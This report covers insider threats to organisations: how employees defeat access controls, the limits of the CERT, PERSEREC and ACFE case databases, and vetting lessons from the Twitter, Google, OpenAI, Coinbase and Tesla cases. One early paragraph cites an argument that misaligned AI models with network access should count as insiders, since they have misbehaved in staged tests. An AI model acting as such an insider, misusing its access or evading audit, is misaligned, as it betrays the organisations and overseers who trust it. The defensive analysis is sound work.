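# How trusted insiders defeat access controls, and which controls have caught them

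## Insiders, access controls and the steps for guarding against them

An insider is a current or former employee, contractor or business partner who has or had authorised access to an organisation's premises, systems or data and misuses it. Examples include a payroll clerk who pays an invented employee and an engineer who logs in after his dismissal through an account that nobody closed. The CERT research team at Carnegie Mellon University has collected more than 3,000 insider cases. Its handbook, *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021), cites a 2017 American survey in which insiders were the known or suspected cause of 20% of electronic crimes. In the same survey, 30% of respondents thought that insiders did worse damage than outsiders.

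Official definitions differ on who counts as an insider. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), applies the word to anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them, whether or not they do harm; its examples include a repair person with a badge. *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* (Cappelli, Moore and colleagues, 2009), an earlier edition of the CERT handbook, uses the term "malicious insider" for someone who intentionally exceeded or misused that access. A committee of the Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA, 2015) reviewed the definitions then in use and concluded that most left out some part of the threat. Several industries had complained that the definitions made it harder to set up insider threat programmes efficiently. The narrow definition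 is more useful for choosing controls, because the wide one covers nearly everyone on the payroll.

These definitions were mostly written with human staff in mind. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a memo from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue that AI models with access to government networks should also count as insiders. They concede that misbehaviour in staged tests does not show how a model will behave in use. The American agency did not go that far when it revised its insider guide in September 2026. According to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), the new text covers AI that someone uses to deceive staff, but not AI agents that hold access of their own.

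### The terms for controls

An access control is any rule or mechanism that determines who may enter, read, change or run something. One example is a badge reader that opens the server room for six named people.

Everyone with a login has some privileges. The glossary entry *privilege* from NIST, the American standards institute, defines these as rights to access something otherwise restricted. Privileged access is the right to configure or override a system, which ordinary users don't have. A database administrator, for example, can create accounts and set what each one can access.

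Least privilege means giving each person only the access their current job needs. A salesperson, for example, gets the price list but not the drawings of unreleased products. In some of the thefts in the CERT collection, salespeople had unnecessary access to products under development. NIST defines least privilege as the minimum access necessary for "assigned tasks", while the *Minimum Cyber Security Standards* (2025) from New Zealand's cyber security centre (NCSC) refers to "pre-approved functions". The New Zealand wording requires slightly more of the organisation, because somebody has to approve the function before the permission can be granted.

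Under a two-person rule, a second authorised person must be present at an action, or approve or review it before it takes effect, as when two bank officials sign a large cashier's cheque. Gardner and colleagues add that both people must be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised step. A manager who approves program code he cannot read follows the procedure but does not meet this condition.

An audit log records which account did what on a system and when. A hospital's log might show that a nurse's account opened a patient's file at 02:14. The log identifies only the account, so anyone reading it has to infer who was at the keyboard.

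### Four kinds of act

Researchers usually sort what insiders do into sabotage, theft of intellectual property, fraud and espionage.

Sabotage is deliberate damage to an organisation's systems, data or equipment, or disruption of its work. CISA also counts failing to follow maintenance procedures as sabotage. The most frequent method on the CERT team's list is modifying critical data, which its researchers counted in 135 incidents. They counted 91 incidents in which the insider deleted critical data and 42 that involved malicious code.

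Theft of intellectual property includes taking designs, source code and trade secrets. In fraud, the insider uses access to get money by deception, often by changing records. A clerk at an American department of motor vehicles worked with three accomplices to issue more than 1,000 false driving licences over five years, charging $800 to $1,600 for each. In espionage, the insider secretly collects information for a foreign government or another rival.

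These categories overlap. Cappelli and colleagues describe an employee of a manufacturer who stole blueprints containing trade secrets worth $100 million and sold them to a Taiwanese competitor, hoping to get a job there. That is theft of intellectual property, but many people would also call it economic espionage. When they examined 118 cases of theft and fraud, they found that the cases divided better by purpose than by act. In one group, insiders stole or altered information for money. In the other, they took information to help them get a new job or start a business. Their guide also excluded espionage involving classified information, which the 2021 edition lists as a category, alongside workplace violence and unintentional incidents. Totals for "theft" or "espionage" in two studies may therefore count different things.

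The sorting is still useful because different people commit different acts. *The CERT Guide to Insider Threats*, a book by the same team, reports that sabotage of computer systems is typically committed by technical staff with privileged access, such as system administrators and programmers, usually for revenge. Age, sex, marital status and ethnicity do not distinguish malicious insiders from anyone else.

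### Three ways of defeating a control

Ruth works in the accounts department of a fictional firm that leases office equipment. She may enter suppliers' invoices and release payments of up to £5,000 alone. The payment system holds larger payments until her colleague Owen approves them. It records every entry, approval and change of settings in an audit log.

Ruth can begin by using the access she already has. She registers a company in her cousin's name and enters a £4,800 invoice from it each month. She has permission for every step, so she never triggers the approval rule. The log is complete and accurate, but it records Ruth entering an invoice and releasing the payment, which is her job, so it won't help anyone until someone doubts that the supplier exists.

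Suppose Ruth wants £40,000 at once. She now needs Owen's approval, so she uses the password he gave her before a holiday to keep invoices from piling up. (If he had been more careful, she might have phoned him and claimed that the software company needed his login to fix a fault.) She enters the invoice as herself and approves it as Owen, so the log shows two authorised people even though she did both steps.

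Ruth can instead change the control itself. She helped install the payment software two years ago, and nobody revoked her administrator rights. She raises the limit from £5,000 to £50,000, releases the payment and restores the old limit after four minutes. She then deletes the firm's only record of the change from the log.

Insiders have done all of this in real cases, sometimes in combination. Gardner and colleagues describe an executive director who had access to his organisation's bank accounts and accounting system. He used this access to write cheques to himself. He then changed the payees' names in the accounts to those of regular vendors and altered bank statements to match invoices he had made up. A court ordered him to repay $400,000.

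A contract software developer used borrowed access after his client dismissed him for poor performance and did not change the password of a shared account. He used that account to get into 24 colleagues' accounts from outside. Controls played little part in the discovery, which came when an employee noticed that someone else had used her username to log in to her computer a few hours earlier.

The handbook's most expensive example of an insider changing the controls is a trader with a computer science degree. His employer gave him access to the source code of its trading system, and he added a backdoor that let him conceal nearly $700 million of losses over several years. In another case, an administrator at an IT company created an extra account before the company revoked his access, then used it after his dismissal to delete customers' data.

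It is hard to say how often insiders tamper with records. Privileged users can log in as other people, edit system logs and falsify monitoring reports. The CERT researchers studied 50 thefts of intellectual property for signs of concealment, but only six had clear information about the method. The more skillfully an insider tampers with records, the less likely anyone is to discover the case and study it.

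Each method also calls for a different remedy. A lower limit on Ruth's own payments, or a colleague who checked that new suppliers were real, would have made it harder for her to pay the monthly invoices. If Owen's login had also required a code from his phone, Ruth could not have used his password unless he read her the code. To guard against the changed limit, the firm needed to remove her old administrator rights and keep the log where no administrator of the payment system could edit it. Gardner and colleagues make the related point that staff can easily get round rules that divide a task between people when only a written policy, and no technical barrier, enforces them.

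### Why defences against outsiders often do nothing

Cappelli and colleagues observe that firewalls, intrusion detection systems and electronic door locks exist mainly to keep strangers out. A firewall filters traffic between networks, but Ruth's computer is already inside the firm's network. An intrusion detection system flags traffic that resembles an attack, but her false invoice travels through the network just as a real one does. Her badge opens the door because she is authorized to enter. She also knows things that a stranger would have to find out, such as which rules the firm enforces loosely and that Owen shares his password.

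Insiders get past security measures "through legitimate means every day", according to O'Reilly's book. This also makes them hard to detect. Mika Aalto, who runs the security company Hoxhunt and so has a product to sell, told SecureWorld that the task is like looking for "needles in boxes of needles", because the people being monitored are authorised users doing their jobs.

Outward-facing defences such as firewalls work against former staff, provided that the organisation has closed every account they could use. Many of the saboteurs in the CERT collection were former staff, and the handbook describes departed workers who got back in through shared accounts, their own unrevoked accounts, or accounts they had created before leaving.

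The other qualification is that controls on insiders also give some protection against outsiders. An outsider who steals an employee's password looks like that employee in the log, but limits on what the employee's account can do restrict him too. This can make spending on such controls easier to justify in an organisation that does not like to think about betrayal.

### Malice, carelessness and whistleblowing

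Owen was wrong to lend his password, but he didn't mean to harm the firm. CISA divides people like him into the negligent, who know the rules and ignore them (holding a secure door open for someone, losing a storage device), and the accidental, who make mistakes such as mistyping an email address and sending a document to a competitor. Many official definitions of insider threat include both. Least privilege limits the damage from both careless and malicious staff. But careless people rarely hide what they did, while malicious insiders adapt to controls, so training and a system that makes the mistake harder will achieve more with careless people than surveillance will.

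Whistleblowers, who disclose information to expose wrongdoing, fit neither of the motives CISA gives for intentional threats, personal benefit and personal grievance. Yet CISA counts unauthorised disclosure among the harms, and Pistillo and colleagues read the official definitions as covering people who believe they are in the right.

In some famous cases the label is in dispute. Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst, sent classified reports and diplomatic cables to WikiLeaks, and Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency, gave classified documents to journalists. Supporters call both whistleblowers, but the American authorities charged them under the Espionage Act.

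A defender can design access controls without settling that argument, because a limit on bulk copying has the same effect on a spy and on a leaker with a cause. The argument matters more for how an organisation treats complaints. Staff who have found real wrongdoing need a way to report it that is not controlled by the people they accuse. If a monitoring team treats complaints as a sign of disloyalty, staff will learn to keep quiet or take them outside the organisation.

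### The order of a defender's tasks

The work starts with an inventory. For each asset whose loss or alteration would do serious harm, Gardner and colleagues would have the organisation write down who has access, what kind of access it is, and how the organisation grants and revokes it. The revised American guide also puts critical assets at the head of its programme, as ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues Updated Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* reports. After that the tasks follow in a rough order, in which most deal with what the ones before them let through:

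1. Judge the evidence on past insiders, since it will guide every later choice.
2. Decide whom to trust with access at all.
3. Limit what each trusted person can reach, administrators included.
4. Require a second person for the actions that could do most harm.
5. Allow for collusion, in which two or more people knowingly cooperate in the misuse and the second person is no safeguard.
6. Read the audit logs for misuse that the permissions allowed.
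7. Prevent sabotage, including logic bombs (code planted to do damage later, at a set time or when a condition is met), because a log that shows the damage afterwards does not bring back the data.
8. Act on warning signs in people's conduct, without treating every unhappy colleague as a suspect.

Small organisations will be able to complete only some of these steps. A firm with one system administrator has no second administrator to approve that person's work, as was true of several victims in the CERT handbook. The handbook suggests giving the log to someone else, who may be a non-technical manager or an independent reviewer, as long as the administrator has no control over the auditing.

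## Judging what the case databases can show

The evidence on past insiders comes mainly from three collections. The CERT team and the US Secret Service collected cases of computer crime by insiders, a research centre of the US defence department collected cases of Americans who spied, and an association of fraud examiners surveys its members about workplace fraud. All three cover only insiders who were caught, and the main difficulty in using them is that those who were not caught may be different.

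### The CERT collection

In 2002 the Secret Service, which investigates financial and computer crime, began the Insider Threat Study with CERT. The researchers looked for incidents between 1996 and 2002 in which current or former staff intentionally misused their access to an American organisation's computer systems. The organisation had to be in a "critical infrastructure" sector, such as banking, energy or government. The researchers found 149 cases by searching news and court databases, the internet and the Secret Service's own files. Later CERT publications round the number to 150.

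*Insider Threat Study* (Kowalski, Cappelli and Moore, 2008), a report on IT and telecommunications companies, describes how the researchers coded the cases. They started from the harm and worked backwards to the moment when the insider first had the idea. They read police reports, court records and news articles, and tried to interview at least one person per case, usually an investigator, a prosecutor or someone from the victim organisation. They also spoke to a few insiders, but used their accounts only when other evidence corroborated them. The researchers then answered several hundred questions about each incident, from the insider's motive to the logs that identified him.

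Many of those questions had no answer in the files. The team calculated each percentage from only the cases that had one, so the denominator changes from line to line. The IT report covers 57 insiders, but its figure of 38% with an earlier arrest is based on 47 of them. *A Risk Mitigation Model*, a conference presentation by Cappelli, Moore and Shaw (2006), reported that 100% of saboteurs had unmet expectations at work, based on only the 25 cases with data on this.

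The collection has grown since then. Cappelli and colleagues had about 250 cases by 2009 and analysed 190 of them, because the rest lacked information or were still in the courts. *An Analysis of Technical Observations in Insider Theft of Intellectual Property Cases* (Hanley, Dean and colleagues, 2011) put the total above 550. The fourth edition of the CERT handbook, the Software Engineering Institute's *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats* (2012), drew on more than 700 cases, and the fifth edition (Collins, Theis and colleagues, 2016) drew on more than 1,000. The 2021 figure is over 3,000.

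CERT's inclusion rule has changed over time, or at least its description of the rule has. The original study's criteria covered the act, country, period and sector, but not conviction. According to O'Reilly's *Insider Threat Database Structure*, an appendix to the CERT team's book, a US court had found the insider guilty in each of more than 700 incidents. Gardner and colleagues also include people whom a court found liable in a civil action.

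CERT also knows less about its cases than the total suggests. Gardner and colleagues' chart of incident types covers 1,314 cases, but their chart of financial losses covers only 1,179. They list only 57 incidents with a disgruntled insider, yet in the 2009 analysis, other people had seen more than half of the 80 saboteurs, or over 40, as disgruntled. The figure for the whole collection is probably low because the coders could not always find out whether an insider was disgruntled. Their sources range from investigators' notes to press reports, and Hanley and colleagues note that the press often leaves out how the insider carried out the attack.

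### CERT's profiles of three kinds of insider

Cappelli and colleagues compared 80 cases of sabotage, 24 of theft for business advantage, and 77 of theft or alteration of information for money, which includes most of what people call fraud. All the cases took place in the United States between 1996 and 2007.

| | Sabotage | Theft or fraud for money | Theft for business advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
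| Typical job | Technical, often system administrator; most had already left | Low-level and non-technical, such as data entry; nearly all current staff | Scientist, programmer or engineer (71%) or sales (29%); three-quarters current staff |
| Motive | Revenge after a dismissal, dispute or other bad event at work | Money | A new job or a competing business |
| Access used | Mostly unauthorised: other people's accounts, shared accounts, backdoor accounts | Authorised in over 75% of cases | Authorised in 88% of cases |
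| Timing | Outside working hours, by remote access | In working hours; about a third of schemes lasted over a year | In working hours; almost 70% within three weeks of resigning |

The last column covers only 24 people, so each counts for about four percentage points. None of them used administrator rights to steal, and Cappelli and colleagues concluded that their cases did not bear out the widespread fear that administrators would. But 24 people are too few to settle whether that fear is justified. If 12% of all such thieves used administrator rights, a random sample of 24 would still include none of them about one time in twenty, and this sample wasn't random.

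### The database of American spies

The US defence department founded the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC) in 1986, after the arrest of John Walker, a Navy radioman who had spied for 20 years. Its database covers American citizens who committed espionage or closely related offences since 1947. The centre's first report, Wood and Wiskoff's *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II* (1992), covered 117 people. The fourth, Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017), covered 209.

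Most of the information comes from newspapers, biographies and published histories, and the researchers searched classified investigative files for facts missing from those sources. Several coders used a detailed codebook to enter the data over the years. Herbig reports only simple counts and percentages, because 209 people are too few for more sophisticated statistics.

The database includes people convicted of espionage, as well as people who defected, died, received immunity or pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, if the evidence against them was clear. It also includes people who only attempted espionage, and about a quarter of those who began spying after 1990 never passed anything on. Some of the 209 people in the database held no security clearance when they began, so figures for the whole group do not describe only people in positions of trust.

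Herbig groups the spies by the year they started, so the most recent group overrepresents those who were caught early. Someone who began in 2010 and lasted as long as Walker would not come to light until 2030. The mix of cases also depends on prosecutors' choices. "Classic" espionage, the passing of controlled national security information to a foreign government, made up 95% of the cases that began in the 1980s and 78% of those since 1990. Herbig attributes the fall to the authorities' growing readiness to treat leaks, export violations and similar offences as espionage.

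Totals vary widely with the inclusion rule. Nowrasteh (2021), in *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration*, counted 1,485 spies between 1990 and 2019, including every identified spy who targeted the government or private organisations on US soil. Herbig counted only American citizens and found 67 who began spying between 1990 and 2015.

### The fraud examiners' survey

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) gets its cases from the people who investigated them. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the 14th edition of a series that began in 1996, covers 2,402 frauds in 143 countries and territories. According to the accounting firm PBMares (2026), examiners investigated and closed all of these cases between January 2024 and September 2025. The cases are far more recent than those in CERT's profiles, and a much smaller share are American.

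The survey also includes cases that no court has heard. The previous edition, ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024), has a section on why victims did not refer frauds to the police. But the survey only covers cases that a certified examiner worked on, so it will usually miss a case where a firm finds a false invoice and just dismisses the clerk.

ACFE's figure for total losses, 5% of an organisation's revenue each year, is the examiners' own estimate, not a sum of the cases. It necessarily includes a guess about frauds they never saw.

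### Insiders who never reach the case file

Suppose Ruth's employer discovers the supplier she invented and lets her resign if she returns the money. CERT would never hear of the case, but ACFE might if the firm had hired a fraud examiner who later answered its survey.

Hanley and colleagues cite a 2010 survey in which respondents reported that organisations had handled 72% of insider events internally, without the police or legal action. Kowalski and colleagues list the usual reasons for keeping cases internal as too little damage, too little evidence, and fear of publicity.

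Undiscovered cases are harder to allow for, because the people who escape discovery are probably better at hiding. As an invented example, suppose that half of 1,000 malicious insiders are careless about covering their tracks and half are careful, and that organisations catch 50% of the careless ones and 5% of the careful ones. The case database then holds 250 careless insiders and 25 careful ones, so 91% of the recorded insiders are careless, although the true share is 50%. Of the 725 whom nobody caught, 475 (66%) are careful.

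The researcher could not detect the mistake from the file, because it would show the same 91% if 91% of insiders really were careless and organisations caught both kinds at the same rate. To tell the two situations apart, the researcher would need the catch rates, which depend on how many people were never caught.

Settling cases quietly does not always make this worse. If victims took 28% of both kinds to court, the file would shrink to 70 careless insiders and 7 careful ones, and the careless would still make up 91% of it. That share would change only if victims took the two groups to court at different rates, for example by prosecuting careless clerks but settling with careful directors.

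This kind of selection may have affected a CERT finding. Cappelli and colleagues report that system logs were important in identifying the insider in all their cases. They also mention victims who could not prosecute because they had mishandled their logs. A collection that requires a conviction will therefore favour cases with good logs, whether or not logs usually identify insiders.

Hiring checks have a similar effect. ASIS International's *Fraud Prevention Background Checks* (2026) reports ACFE's finding that 88% of fraudsters had passed their pre-employment checks without a red flag. Applicants whom employers turned away never had the chance to defraud them, so this figure doesn't show that the checks are useless.

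### Missing comparisons

The collections contain no matching group of honest staff. Folsom Local News' *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag* (2026) reports that most offenders in ACFE's 2026 cases had shown some warning sign in their behavior. To judge whether such signs are useful, an employer would also need to know how many honest colleagues show them. A red flag would be well worth following up if 10% of honest colleagues showed one, but almost useless if 80% did. CERT's finding about unmet expectations has the same weakness. The examples in the presentation include salary, promotion, deadlines and relations with coworkers, and few employees are content with all of those.

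In one instance, the researchers did compare insiders with the wider workforce. Kowalski and colleagues found that 91% of the insiders at IT companies were men, which is less striking given that 73% of all Americans in computer and mathematical jobs were men. Cappelli and colleagues, who had similar figures for sabotage, advised against focusing on male employees.

Insider profiles also depend on which kinds of organizations the researchers studied. Kowalski, Conway and colleagues (2008) applied the same method to government agencies for the same years. Half of their 38 insiders were women, 58% worked in administrative or support jobs, and 90% were current employees. At the IT companies, 63% of insiders held technical jobs and 47% had already left. Averaging these two groups would not produce a profile of the "typical insider" at a hospital or a research laboratory.

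The cases are also old, which probably matters more for methods than for motives. People still take revenge for being dismissed, but the profile of the saboteur who connects remotely outside working hours comes from a period that ended in 2007, when far fewer people worked from home. Today that profile would fit a large part of an ordinary workforce.

### What the cases can still answer

The researchers acknowledge many of these limits. Kowalski and colleagues say their findings apply only to the known cases, but argue that an account of real crimes is still useful to people trying to prevent more. Hanley and colleagues consider the CERT database the strongest available source on actual incidents. Gardner and colleagues defend it on the grounds that surveys, artificial data and anonymised company records all have problems of confidentiality or validity.

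In annual surveys, the Secret Service, CERT and *CSO Magazine* asked security executives whether their organisations had suffered an insider incident. The share answering yes was 41% in 2004, 39% in 2005 and 55% in 2006. In 2006 respondents attributed 27% of electronic crimes to insiders, or 32% when crimes of unknown source are excluded.

These replies justify using the cases for some purposes. A single well-documented case is enough to show that something can happen, however rare it is. One case shows that a log can incriminate the wrong person. A network administrator at a government agency downloaded a logic bomb, then altered the network logs so that his supervisor appeared to have sabotaged the system. The agency put the supervisor on leave. An outside specialist later established that someone had downloaded the logic bomb while the supervisor was away from the office.

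Cases can also show, step by step, how a control failed. A customer service representative at another agency had limited authority to cancel bills. When his supervisor went on long sick leave, he obtained her password and used her wider authority to reduce bills for a fee. After a promotion moved him away from the billing computers, he recruited a former colleague to continue the scheme. It cost the agency more than $3 million, almost all of which it later recovered. An organisation can check for each of these weaknesses without knowing how common they are elsewhere.

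Large differences between types of insider are also fairly reliable. Only 5 of the 77 insiders who committed fraud by stealing or altering information for money were former employees, while most of the saboteurs were. If former staff were equally common in both crimes, uneven detection could explain this gap only if the bias towards catching former rather than current staff were at least 14 times stronger in sabotage than in fraud. Smaller differences, such as 55% against 45%, are much less reliable.

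An employer cannot use the cases to estimate what share of staff will turn malicious, or what share of people with a particular trait will. The cases are also poor evidence about prevention. If a control stops an insider before he does any harm, there is usually no crime for CERT to collect, so a control that seldom appears in the files may be useless or very effective.

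## Deciding whom to give access

Vetting means checking a person's history, finances and connections before giving them access, and sometimes periodically afterwards. The first check may expose an applicant who wants the job in order to steal, but it can find little in someone who turns against their employer only later, for example by taking a bribe after six years.

### Volunteers and recruits among American spies

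Most of the Americans in PERSEREC's espionage database volunteered to spy. *Espionage*, a briefing text that draws on one of the centre's reports, puts the number of volunteers at 73, or 62.9%, most of whom contacted foreign representatives. Foreign intelligence agents recruited fewer than a quarter, and friends or relatives recruited others. The proportions were similar when the count had grown to 140 people, of whom 87 had volunteered, 29 had been recruited by foreign services and 24 by friends or family.

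Recruits may be more common than these figures suggest, because volunteers risk exposure when they make contact. They may walk into an embassy that the FBI is watching, or write to an undercover agent posing as a foreign officer. A competent intelligence service teaches its recruits to avoid such mistakes. Even so, warning staff about friendly strangers does nothing about people who go looking for a buyer.

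The evidence on whether spies were already disloyal when hired is less direct. The median volunteer began spying at 30, and the median age for those recruited by a foreign intelligence service was 35. Most people have been working for some years by then. Some well-known spies had served far longer. John Walker had been in the US Navy for a decade or more when he offered his services to the Soviet embassy. Aldrich Ames had worked for the CIA for about two decades when he began selling secrets in 1985, and he passed two lie-detector tests while spying.

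Ana Montes is the best-known exception. Cuban intelligence recruited her before she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985, so she was the kind of applicant a hiring check should stop, but she spied there for 16 years. Together with the ages, the three cases suggest that most spies turned after they were hired, though three famous cases are not a representative sample.

### Thefts for foreign companies and governments

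Findings about spies who stole government secrets may not apply to engineers with access to commercial ones. In *Spotlight On*, Collins, Spooner and colleagues (2013) examined 29 cases from the CERT collection in which an insider used computers to steal intellectual property from an American organisation for a foreign beneficiary. They excluded classified and export-controlled information.

In six cases the foreign organisation made the first approach and supplied money or technical help. In 11 the insider made the offer. In the remaining 12 the two sides were in contact, but the researchers could not tell which side had initiated contact. Volunteers therefore made up between 38% and 79% of the group. PERSEREC's figure falls inside that range, but the range is too wide to confirm it.

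In one of the cases, the approach was gradual. A senior research engineer at a manufacturer accepted an invitation to lecture in his country of birth, and during the trip a foreign company offered him consulting work. It paid him over $150,000 in more than five years for trade secrets worth an estimated $45 million, and he had the money sent to relatives. His employer found out only when it interviewed a job applicant who had worked for the foreign company. In another case, an employee of the victim organization reported a suspected insider because a foreign competitor's technology had improved so quickly.

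The thieves rarely needed technical skill. Where Collins and colleagues knew the method, nobody had used malicious code or exploited a software flaw. Of the 21 insiders whose level of access was known, eleven had permission to open what they stole, and six had accounts but no permission for that material. The other four had no authorised computer access, so they bribed colleagues, stole passwords or tricked people into helping.

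### Twitter and the Saudi government

Ahmad Abouammo joined Twitter in 2013 and managed its media partnerships in the Middle East and North Africa, as El Financiero's *Exempleado de Twitter, acusado de espiar en Arabia Saudita* reports. He dealt with Saudi officials as part of his job. According to the prosecution, one of them gave him a luxury watch at a meeting in London in late 2014. Abouammo then looked up private details of Twitter users who criticised the kingdom, and the official paid $200,000 into a Lebanese bank account in the name of Abouammo's father.

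Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi engineer who helped keep Twitter's site running, did not need users' personal data for his work. Prosecutors said that he met the same official in Washington in May 2015 and began looking up accounts within about a week of his return. Over the next six months he opened the data of more than 6,000 users. Prosecutors also found notes in which he asked for a permanent job in return.

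The *New York Times* later reported that Western intelligence officials had warned Twitter that the Saudis were grooming Alzabarah. Twitter's managers questioned him in December 2015, took his laptop and sent him home. He flew to Saudi Arabia the next day and has never stood trial.

Abouammo had left the company by then. When FBI agents came to his house in Seattle in 2018, he gave them a false invoice to explain one of the payments. A San Francisco jury convicted him in 2022 of acting as an unregistered foreign agent, money laundering, falsifying a record and other charges, and the judge sentenced him to three and a half years in prison. An appeals court upheld the convictions in 2024. In December 2025 the Supreme Court agreed to hear a further appeal on whether prosecutors could try the invoice charge in San Francisco, since he had made the document in Seattle.

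### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, in 2019 to work on software for its AI data centres. His job gave him access to confidential files about Google's chips and the systems that link them, and in May 2022 he began copying these files. According to the indictment, he pasted the contents into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. This helped him avoid detection for more than a year.

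Soon after the copying began, a young Beijing technology company offered to make him its chief technology officer for about $15,000 a month. By 2023 he had also founded his own AI company in China and was its chief executive. He kept his job at Google and told nobody there about either company. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building so that he would appear to be at work.

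Google noticed an upload that Ding made from China in December 2023. He told an investigator that he only wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Later that month, after he had resigned, Google learned that he had presented his company to investors in Beijing. It then locked his laptop, reviewed his network activity and found the earlier uploads.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Collins and colleagues explain that economic espionage requires the thief to have known or intended that the act would benefit a foreign government or its agents, while theft of trade secrets covers a benefit to anyone other than the owner. A court overturned the espionage convictions in August, but Ding still faced sentencing in September for the thefts. An employer trying to keep its designs private loses as much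 either way, but the case is weaker evidence of recruitment by a state than it appeared from the January headlines.

### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, who had worked as an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. He is a Saudi citizen with permanent US residence. The single charge is that he used, or tried to use, a device to intercept oral communications. He has pleaded not guilty, and the case is unfinished.

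According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found a recorder on 30 September in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room, where someone had hidden it in toilet paper about two days earlier. Security cameras had filmed Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to enter it or attend meetings there. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reproduces a photograph, released by the prosecutors, that is said to show him planting another device on 5 October.

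Prosecutors say one of his devices held 540 recordings, including dozens of OpenAI meetings (The Times of Israel, *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*). They also say he had AI-generated transcripts sorted by date and content (Focal News, *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ*, 2026), opened a folder called "Saudi Gov Docs", and used an internal tool to ask about OpenAI's meetings with a Saudi ministry and HUMAIN, a Saudi state AI company (UA.News, *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*). OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed model weights (the learned numbers in a trained AI model), source code or customer data.

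The evidence of an approach is a series of WhatsApp messages in which, prosecutors say, a member of the Saudi royal family tried several times to recruit the engineer for an AI initiative in the kingdom. The Standard's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* quotes one message saying that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the US did. He replied "100", a common way of agreeing. This could also be an ordinary exchange about a job. Prosecutors have not publicly alleged that anyone paid him for recordings, and in one filing they left open whether he wanted to help a foreign government, improve his own business prospects, or both.

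His lawyers have answered much of the rest. Prosecutors pointed to electronic devices in his home, which the defence said monitored heating, water use and the cat's litter box, according to Metz and Mekelburg, in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*. Prosecutors also pointed to one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for 12 October. The defence said that his wife had to leave by that date under immigration rules, that he was about to start parental leave, and that he had an interview for American citizenship in November. A Saudi naval officer paid for the flight that his wife and son eventually took, but the officer was his wife's brother-in-law.

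In November, according to The Times of Israel, prosecutors conceded that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan was a spy, a foreign agent or a thief of trade secrets. At a hearing a few days later, one of them said that investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer. Both statements can be true, since an engineer may have such material for his work. Judge Alex Tse, who had refused bail in October, said that there was "no spy story" before him and ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor and a curfew.

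The next day, prosecutors asked for him to be returned to custody, citing his contacts with Saudi officials. His lawyer replied that he had complied with every condition and would not flee. The hearing on that request was on 3 December. The trial is set for 20 January 2027, but the defence plans to seek a delay.

### Bribes from criminals

Criminal groups also buy access, often from people whose jobs don't seem sensitive. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed support contractors outside the United States to copy customers' details from its support system. The contractors could see names, addresses, account balances and images of identity documents, but not passwords or the keys that control customers' funds. The criminals wanted the details so they could pose as Coinbase and persuade customers to hand over money.

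The theft affected almost 70,000 people. Coinbase had noticed some contractors opening records without a business reason and had dismissed them months before it understood the scale of the scheme. The criminals then demanded $20 million to keep quiet. Coinbase refused, offered the same sum as a reward for information, and estimated its costs at $180 million to $400 million. In December 2025 its chief executive announced that Indian police had arrested a former support agent.

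In 2020 Egor Kriuchkov, a Russian citizen, tried to bribe a Russian-speaking employee of Tesla's Nevada factory. He took the employee out with friends and eventually offered him $1 million to put malicious software on Tesla's network, so that Kriuchkov's associates could steal data and threaten to publish it. The employee told Tesla, which told the FBI, and he recorded further meetings for the agents. Kriuchkov pleaded guilty to conspiracy in 2021. The court sentenced him to the ten months he had already served, and he then faced deportation.

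Tesla had no technical means of learning about a conversation in a bar. It depended on an employee who was willing to turn down a large sum and knew whom to tell. This is probably the best argument for giving staff an easy way to report such approaches, and for thanking them when they do. Employees won't report a stranger who bought them dinner if they expect to lose their clearance or their job over it.

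### What a check could have found, and when

An ordinary hiring check covers identity, criminal record, education and past jobs. A security clearance check also examines debts, foreign relatives and contacts, and travel. Continuing checks repeat some of this automatically and require staff to report changes in their lives.

| Case | Visible at hiring | Visible only later |
|---|---|---|
| Abouammo, Twitter | Foreign ties, but no criminal record | An expensive gift from an official; money in a relative's account abroad |
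| Alzabarah, Twitter | Saudi citizenship | A meeting with a Saudi official; thousands of look-ups outside his job |
| Ding, Google | Chinese citizenship; the copying began three years later | A second job, a company of his own, long absences |
| Alfozan, OpenAI (allegations) | Degrees from MIT and Berkeley; internships at Meta, Microsoft and SAP; ties to Saudi Arabia | Job offers from a member of the royal family; visits to a room he had no authority to use |
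| Support contractors, Coinbase | Probably little, unless they had taken bribes before | Opening customer records without a reason |
| Employee, Tesla | Nothing of concern | The offer, which he reported |

Nothing in the middle column would have justified turning anyone away. In court, Abouammo's lawyer stressed his clean record, and The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026) describes Alfozan's career, which would appeal to most technology companies. A clearance investigator would have asked more about foreign contacts, but Abouammo's dealings with the Saudi official began after Twitter hired him, because of his job there.

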